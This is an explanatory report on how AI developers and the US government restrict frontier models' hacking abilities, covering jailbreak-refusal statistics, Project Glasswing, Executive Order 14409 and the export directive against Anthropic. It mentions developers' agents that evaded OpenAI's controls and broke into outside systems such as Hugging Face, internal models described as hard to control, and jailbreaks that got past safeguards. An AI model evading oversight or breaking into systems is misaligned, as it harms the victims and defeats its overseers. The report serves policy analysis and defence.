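The best-known figure measures only the first layer, the model's own refusals. OpenAI tested the model alone on a fixed set of prompts designed to get around those refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests (95% confidence interval 88.4–94.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9–64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

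However, the comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had AI systems write the prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from a system whose work OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is some evidence that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise familiar tricks. Cyber was Astra's weakest category. Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the requests about biology and violence.

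An attacker can try again after failing, so a rate of 91.5% gives less protection than it may seem to. The figures in the table hold if each try succeeds independently, with a probability of 8.5% against Astra and 41% against Sol.

| Tries | GPT-5.6 Sol: at least one success | GPT-6 Astra: at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 9% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | over 99% | 59% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 89% |

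On these assumptions, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to get one harmful answer from Astra, compared with two or three from Sol. That is an improvement, but a determined attacker would still need less than an afternoon.

In practice, an attacker's attempts aren't independent. A model may refuse a request however often the attacker rewords it, and a jailbreak that works once may keep working. An intrusion may also take dozens of steps, so one harmful answer may not be enough. Attackers therefore look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests without changes, and OpenAI concentrates its testing on these.

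The other layers change the calculation considerably. Suppose the classifiers stop 95% of the harmful answers that Astra would otherwise give. An attacker who tries 100 times then has about a 35% chance of at least one success. If OpenAI bans the account after 20 tries, the chance falls to about 8%. Bans matter because an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get past almost any filter. The 95% figure is illustrative, and a jailbreak that gets past the model's own safeguards might get past the classifiers too.

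OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits even with its safeguards in place. It says it has since added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and whether the model remains capable, so they could have found narrower ones. OpenAI's testers also had advantages that an attacker lacks, including being able to see the model's reasoning. Part of their work used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or about 23 years on one chip.

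None of this is independent proof that the safeguards prevent misuse by the public. The outside record is short but fairly encouraging. OpenAI's normal filters stopped GPT-5.5 from making any progress in ExploitGym, and Anthropic's review of misuse up to August found no malicious hacking using its Fable and Mythos models.

### Project Glasswing

Safeguards that block attackers also hinder defenders, who need to find flaws and sometimes prove that the flaws are dangerous. Anthropic addressed this in April by giving only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview.

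*Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) lists Google, Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Anthropic set the price at $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes, several times what many developers charge for an ordinary model. Anthropic's credits of up to $100 million went towards this cost.

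Within two months, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people.

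Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws had been fixed. It acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them, and said it would gradually shift its help to those tasks. Partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before release. But in April, over 99% of the flaws that Anthropic itself had found were still unpatched, so the number found is a poor measure of how much safer the software has become.

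### Fable, Mythos and Daybreak

Fifty or even 200 partners are a tiny share of the world's defenders. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. To reach them, it wanted to release a model as capable as Mythos to everyone, but wrote that this would require safeguards it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

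The company released Fable 5 to the public seven days later. It may have finished its work that week, or it may have accepted weaker safeguards than the ones it had described. The short interval is a good reason for outside tests of Fable's protections.

Anthropic replaced a single restricted model with two versions of the same model, Fable and Mythos. OpenAI has a similar arrangement through Daybreak, its programme for giving vetted defenders more help. The Daybreak Blue level allows advanced defensive work.

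| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General users | Fable, which passes risky cyber requests to a weaker model | Astra, with advanced cyber work blocked |
| Approved users | Mythos, with some safeguards lifted | Astra through Daybreak Blue, with more defensive work allowed |
| Who can apply | Organisations | Organisations, and individuals who verify their identity |

According to OpenAI, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build an exploit that demonstrates a flaw when users had ordinary access, and 92% when they had Daybreak Blue. On requests to attack a system as an authorised test, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even for approved users, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced hacking requests.

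These figures also show how valuable a stolen Daybreak account would be. The protection that vetting provides depends on how well approved users secure their accounts, and attackers already steal AI credentials. OpenAI lists this risk in its assessment, requires individual members to switch on extra account security, and keeps monitoring approved users.

The restrictions also hinder ordinary users. Customers complained that the first Fable model refused too many legitimate requests, and Anthropic tried to address this in its September update, along with worries about cost and data sharing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. A town hall technician checking whether an old server is at risk may get less help than a bank with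 an approved account.

### How much time limited release buys

Limited release can only delay attackers' access to these abilities. Its value depends on how long other developers take to release an equally capable model without effective safeguards, and on how much defenders can fix before then.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had used different tests and estimated a lag of four to seven months.

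AISI's later work suggests a similar gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights became public in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 from June on three new cyber ranges, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The ranges had stronger defences than AISI's older ones, and neither model finished the hardest one.

Open-weight models trail closed models by less in general ability than in hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability on 3 December. A general ranking would therefore understate how much time defenders have.

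Six and a half months is about 200 days. In Verizon's data, organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw completely, so for a typical organisation to be safe in time, someone would have to find the flaw, check it and write the patch within about 155 days of the limited release. That is feasible for Microsoft or Apple but much harder for a volunteer project that receives hundreds of reports at once. Half of all organisations would need the patch even sooner, because they take longer than the median to install it.

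Anthropic argues in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that Project Glasswing gave defenders a useful head start, but that it has ended because GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits by itself. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models in 6 to 12 months.

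GLM-5.3 also had weak safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison. The US government's CAISI separately found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Better refusals would help only a little, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them.

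Publishing a security fix can put users at risk until they receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the days between Mozilla publishing a fix for Firefox and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Loading a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read a victim's files and steal their saved passwords.

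This finding weakens the case for giving defenders a better flaw-finder without also speeding up their updates. Each flaw that a Glasswing partner finds in open-source software leads to a public fix, and attackers who didn't know about the flaw can learn of it from the fix before users install it.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical disclosures in the autumn that people named "Black October", including flaws in PHP and the coding platform GitLab. Emergency responders were overstretched, but Lambert took their effort as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs.

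The best argument for limited release still holds despite these problems. A delay of a few months is useful even if it is too short to fix everything, because an attacker with GLM-5.3 can't use the serious flaws that partners patched before August against an updated machine. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without strong safeguards, attackers and defenders would have started searching for flaws on the same day, and defenders would also have had to write, test and distribute patches.

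### What limited release can't keep from attackers

AISLE's work with small open models raised the question of whether attackers need Mythos. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that smaller models might match Mythos if the person using them had more skill and better tools.

If Eriksen is right, limited release mostly holds back less skilled attackers. That is still useful, because there are many more of them than skilled attackers. Limited release does less against a state intelligence service, which has the skill to get more out of a weaker model and the resources to steal a better one.

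Secret hacking tools have leaked before. In 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools that experts widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Attackers then used some of the code in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks ever. Mythos is different in that partners in Project Glasswing use it over the internet and never hold a copy. Anthropic could cut off access stolen from a partner, but it couldn't withdraw the model if someone stole the model itself.

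### Who gets protected

Small organisations are mostly outside these programmes, but they benefit indirectly. A town hall, for example, isn't a Glasswing partner, but it runs software from Microsoft and other companies that are. When those companies fix a flaw, the town hall only needs to install the update. Anthropic probably protected more people by choosing partners whose software many others depend on than it would have by sharing the same access among small organisations.

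Suppliers won't find problems in the town hall's own setup, such as an administrator password that nobody changed or a payroll computer that shares a network with the public website. Small firms that write software for a few dozen councils may also not have been important enough to become partners. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses its publicly available models to scan code and suggest patches. It may help those small firms, but not the town hall, which has no code of its own to scan.

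Open-source developers have a stronger complaint about being left out, because so much other software depends on their work. Anthropic has included the Linux Foundation and promised help for other maintainers, but it still decides who qualifies.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, described a "governance gap" in which people start using these systems for hacking faster than policymakers can write rules for them. A company that chooses partners also has commercial reasons to prefer large customers. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic turned away a deserving defender for this reason, but outsiders can't check because they have no list of rejected applicants.

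Governments, rather than developers, could choose who can use these models, which would make the choice more accountable. It would also give officials who want to use hacking tools a say in who receives the means to defend against them.

### Models that stay inside the company

The strictest limit a developer can set is to keep a model inside the company. In August, Anthropic disclosed a system it called "Model 2", which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release it but used it heavily for programming and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described Model 2 as one of many experimental versions it trains without intending to sell, so the decision not to release it wasn't necessarily about safety.

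By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that the models had advanced quickly in cybersecurity, mathematics, science and AI research, and had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

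An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Given the number of sources, the worry is probably widespread. But outsiders can't tell how much of the danger concerns hacking, because the sources were anonymous and Mills did not name the models or publish any test results. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, which gave them a motive to talk to a reporter, though a legitimate one.

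Anthropic's reply is hard to dispute. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so the model had no customers to vet or refuse. Keeping a model internal also means that outside users and researchers, who might notice a problem, can't use it. If developers keep their strongest models to themselves, the public will depend even more on the people allowed to test those models inside the companies.

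## United States: testing models before release

Until Mythos, American developers largely decided for themselves when to release a new model. The government began to get involved in April 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met banks to discuss the cyberattack risk. Among the possible victims, banks were a sensible place to start because an attack on one large bank can disrupt others through shared payment systems.

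Officials need to know what the models can do before they can tell banks how much to prepare. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements that give it no power to stop a release. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The week before, White House staff had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for a more formal arrangement. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them. The White House's cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

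The first version of the resulting executive order was reportedly much stricter than the one Trump signed. It proposed a mandatory 90-day review, while OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for 14 days, according to a summary of press reports by Tech Jacks Solutions. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly lobbied Trump against the draft. The White House has not confirmed these details. However, *New AI Executive Order* (2026), by Cooper, Cease and colleagues, recounts that the administration withdrew an earlier version when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing.

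A 90-day review would have been long for the industry, because a model could still have been under review when its successor was ready. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after it began previewing GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that. However, the 30 days in the final order are fewer than a typical organisation takes to patch a flaw completely.

### What Executive Order 14409 contains

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has one part on testing models and another on defending computer systems. The testing part works as follows:

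1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability, in consultation with other agencies.
2. The director of the NSA determines when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" receives it.
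5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. A developer that used all 30 days and then gave partners two weeks of early access would delay its public launch by about six weeks. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so it does not cover a model that is dangerous only in other ways.

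Every step is voluntary for developers. Trump's order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's decision couldn't sue under it.

In the defensive part, Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, check that they are real, and decide which to fix first. This could prevent a lot of duplicate work. If ten companies scan the same free software with similar models, its volunteer maintainers may have to read ten reports of the same flaw.

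The White House announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July and said it had already begun collecting and ranking flaws. It didn't name the companies taking part. Companies that share information this way rely on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which were due to expire on 30 September. A senior official acknowledged that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the programme. In August, the Senate passed an extension, but only until 11 December.

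The order also directs CISA to make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools can include covered frontier models where appropriate. That would help with the unequal access left by Project Glasswing, but the order provides no new money. It only required officials to check whether existing grants could support people developing AI tools that find flaws.

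Under another section, the attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, specifically including those who use AI agents to take data unlawfully. This section is aimed at misuse, and it is much less clear how it would apply to a developer whose agent broke into another organisation without being told to.

### The claim that Mythos broke into classified systems

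In June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had broken into almost all classified systems within hours. Taken literally, his claim went well beyond any published test. The first public report of a model taking over a hardened network came from AISI in December and concerned two newer OpenAI models.

Officials later clarified that finding flaws is not the same as exploiting them. The correction matters a lot, especially because an outside attacker would also have to reach the machines, and classified networks are normally separate from the public internet.

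The public doesn't know which systems were involved, how much access the model had, or how serious the flaws were. Warner's statement is therefore good evidence that people with access to secret information were alarmed, but weak evidence that Mythos could take over a classified network. Even if Mythos only found flaws, officials had a reason to hurry, since a foreign intelligence service with a similar model might find the same ones.

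### A finished framework that nobody published

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. Two days after that deadline, a White House official said the framework was complete but wouldn't describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so many people had expected to be able to read it. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

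White House staff went through the framework with invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies left out of the meeting knew nothing of its contents. In a second report that day, Axios described some of them, relying on people briefed on the meetings:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of either condition.
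- During the government's review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

Reviewers get a better idea of what customers will receive when the model is nearly finished. But a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing.

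Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September when no agency had produced anything. Its lawyers argued in the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. They asked for the documents by the end of the month.

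The framework was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government and narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government refused to release anything, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

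Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One was a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another, a 24 May draft of the executive order, included a discussion of legal authorities.

The government withheld the framework under Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information; Exemption 3, which covers information that another law keeps secret; and Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations and legally privileged material. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or only some passages may be classified, but the government told Protect Democracy that it couldn't release even part of it. Exemption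 5 also seems an odd fit for a finished document that officials had already discussed with outside companies.

### Reasons for the secrecy, and replies

Defenders of the decision cite national security and say the framework will keep changing as the technology does. There is a good case for hiding the benchmark itself. A developer that knew which tasks the NSA used could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which abilities worried the government most.

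The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker. "There is no good reason to hide how the program works," Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal (2026). De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites export controls as a precedent. For decades, the government has published the encryption strength or computing performance at which its controls apply while keeping its assessment methods classified, so companies could work out their obligations without learning anything that would help a spy.

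De Mooy doubts that a published figure for computing power would be enough on its own. Computing power is easy to measure before training begins, but a developer can structure its work to stay under a limit. Further training can also give a model dangerous abilities without much extra computing. De Mooy therefore wants a simple public threshold for selecting models for a closer look, followed by tests of what they can do.

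Secrecy might also keep companies that were not briefed from volunteering, because they knew too little about the terms, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The largest developers already have terms, so the problem mainly affects newer companies whose next model might qualify.

The public also learns less from government tests than it used to. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI, days after Trump signed the order, to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI's later finding about the Chinese model GLM-5.3 became public, so any such instruction wasn't absolute. De Mooy suggests publishing yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, which wouldn't reveal a flaw or a method.

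### The NSA as both author and judge of the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a fault, no outsider has enough access to notice it. By contrast, Epoch could correct for the impossible tasks in ExploitGym because the test's makers disclosed them.

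The order leaves some room for doubt, since it gives the Treasury and CISA a share in developing the benchmark and requires the NSA director to consult several other officials. But consultation among agencies with access to the same secret test is not an independent check.

Another concern is that the NSA might want to keep some of the zero-days a model finds for its own use. The review could give it up to 30 days alone with a model that is very good at finding them. The order provides for limits on how the government uses a developer's model, but outsiders can't check whether those limits would require the NSA to pass flaws to the clearinghouse.

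The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres to assess the evaluation standards. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

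An outside assessor would add time and cost, but the delay looks manageable. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network in four days, so a centre with its tests ready could probably finish well within 30 days. Independence is a harder problem, because the Pentagon sponsors several of these centres and also includes the NSA, whose work they would be checking. They would be more independent of developers than of the NSA. A second group of experts could still catch technical mistakes that the first missed.

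### Who counts as a trusted partner

A trusted partner can look for weaknesses in its own systems with a model that attackers don't have yet. The government has published no criteria for choosing partners. In early August, De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 and warned that researchers, small firms and civil society groups might never have the standing to negotiate access.

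In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries that an administration could give early access to its own party's national committee but not to the other party's. It has no evidence that this has happened. But secret criteria would make such political favouritism hard to detect, and the list of rejected applicants is also secret, as it is for Project Glasswing.

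There may be a good reason not to publish the partners' names, since attackers would then know whose accounts were worth stealing, but this doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A regional water utility could then find out whether it qualified, and a refusal would be easier to question.

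In October, Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions*, whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It didn't prevent OpenAI from letting Britain's AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November.

### How voluntary the review is

Critics with very different politics have argued that developers can't really refuse. As early as June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto system of compulsory approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, thought it could become more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done.

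Their main evidence is that, soon after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, and OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may well decide that agreeing to a review is safer than declining.

The government can answer that the order expressly rules out licensing. It would also need a law from Congress or some other legal power to force a developer to take part. De Mooy accepts this and thinks companies may want the review, because they could tell customers that their model had passed it. Both sides can be right, since the framework itself may be voluntary while the threat of separate powers makes refusing risky.

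De Mooy wants a fixed deadline after which the developer can release the model unless the government names a specific legal power to stop it. The government would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to define that power and make it subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

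The developers who cause most concern can also stay out of a voluntary system. The framework excludes open models. *Axios' What Trump's AI framework means for China (2026)* quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for China's open models. Chinese developers have little reason to seek the US government's approval. The administration has considered other measures, including trade restrictions and an official warning against using Chinese models.

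The exclusion still leaves a large gap, because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. So a review before launch, like limited release, can only delay attackers' access to these abilities.

Another limitation, according to De Mooy, is that the government reviews models one at a time. Some dangers arise when many agents work together, share what they learn and use each other's tools, as the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case did. A benchmark that tests a single agent on a single task could miss such dangers.

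### Legal duties to report

The executive order doesn't require developers to tell anyone when a model breaks into a real system. State laws set the clearest duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

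These deadlines apply only if a break-in counts as a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, includes autonomous cyberattacks among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, but sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Smaller events generally count only if someone is hurt, or if a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

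Most of the known break-ins by developers' own models probably fall below that threshold. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, though the agents' evasion of OpenAI's controls might have qualified. The Medicare break-in seems even less likely to qualify. Developers send their SB 53 reports to a state emergency office, so the law wouldn't have ensured that the Australian government heard any sooner.

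Members of Congress have proposed several federal alternatives. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, and whether it covers a model depends on computing power.

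The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight to a civilian-led system. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argued that oversight belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A civilian-led system would address the complaint about the NSA's double role more fully than outside assessors would. However, a civilian agency would still need the NSA's expertise and some classified information to judge whether a model could break into well-defended networks.

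Federal legislation could also weaken the state laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that a bipartisan draft released in early June would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If those included California's and New York's reporting rules, developers could have fewer duties to report, unless Congress replaced those rules. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January.

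## United States: how two developers' models were held back

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department was using its separate powers over exports, so the requirement didn't contradict the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

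### The directive to Anthropic

Within two days of Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak and told the company. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

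At 1 p.m. on 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. The source said officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic left the models running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, including its own foreign employees and foreign nationals living in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

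Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, but it couldn't reliably check each user's nationality. So it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans, whom the directive didn't cover.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the directive. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that one of those added was a South Korean telecoms company the administration suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked.

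### How serious the jailbreak was

Administration officials believed the jailbreak gave users the model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

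The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had done very badly on ExploitBench. The demonstration is therefore poor evidence that somebody has unlocked Mythos.

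Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and tested only the flaws in the report. An attacker who used the same jailbreak on harder targets might have got more from Fable than from Haiku.

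In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the directive was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have believed this and still thought the underlying model too dangerous to risk a jailbreak, but the government has not explained its reasoning.

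The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), officials said the company at first refused to treat the jailbreak as a real problem. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything, and the company said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Another source made the weaker claim to Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected. No public document shows whether the government approved the release or simply didn't object.

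### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The government did not publish Lutnick's letter, so lawyers first had to guess at its legal basis. Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lutnick had relied on two powers:

- **Export Control Reform Act of 2018:** the Commerce Department can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
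- **Export Administration Regulations:** the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an item that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

The department has often used private notices, called "is-informed" letters, to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The second power concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick used it to cut off all foreigners, including citizens of close allies.

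It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, Anthropic's servers generate the answer and send it back as text. They don't send the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers whether export controls could apply to the weights, the answers or the use of the model.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The model's weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly.

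The model's answers do cross the border. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a hacking tool might qualify, though harmless answers such as recipes would not. This could justify restricting dangerous answers, but it justifies banning all use only if Anthropic's filters can't separate them from the rest.

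Lutnick's directive covered all use, which is the part hardest to defend as an export control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying code or technology. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

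The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, access to the model might amount to access to its technology.

Harvard Law Review doubts that a court would accept this. The deemed-export rule does not cover the compiled form of a program, which computers run and people can hardly read, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. By the same reasoning, an answer from Fable probably isn't an export just because it could be used for distillation.

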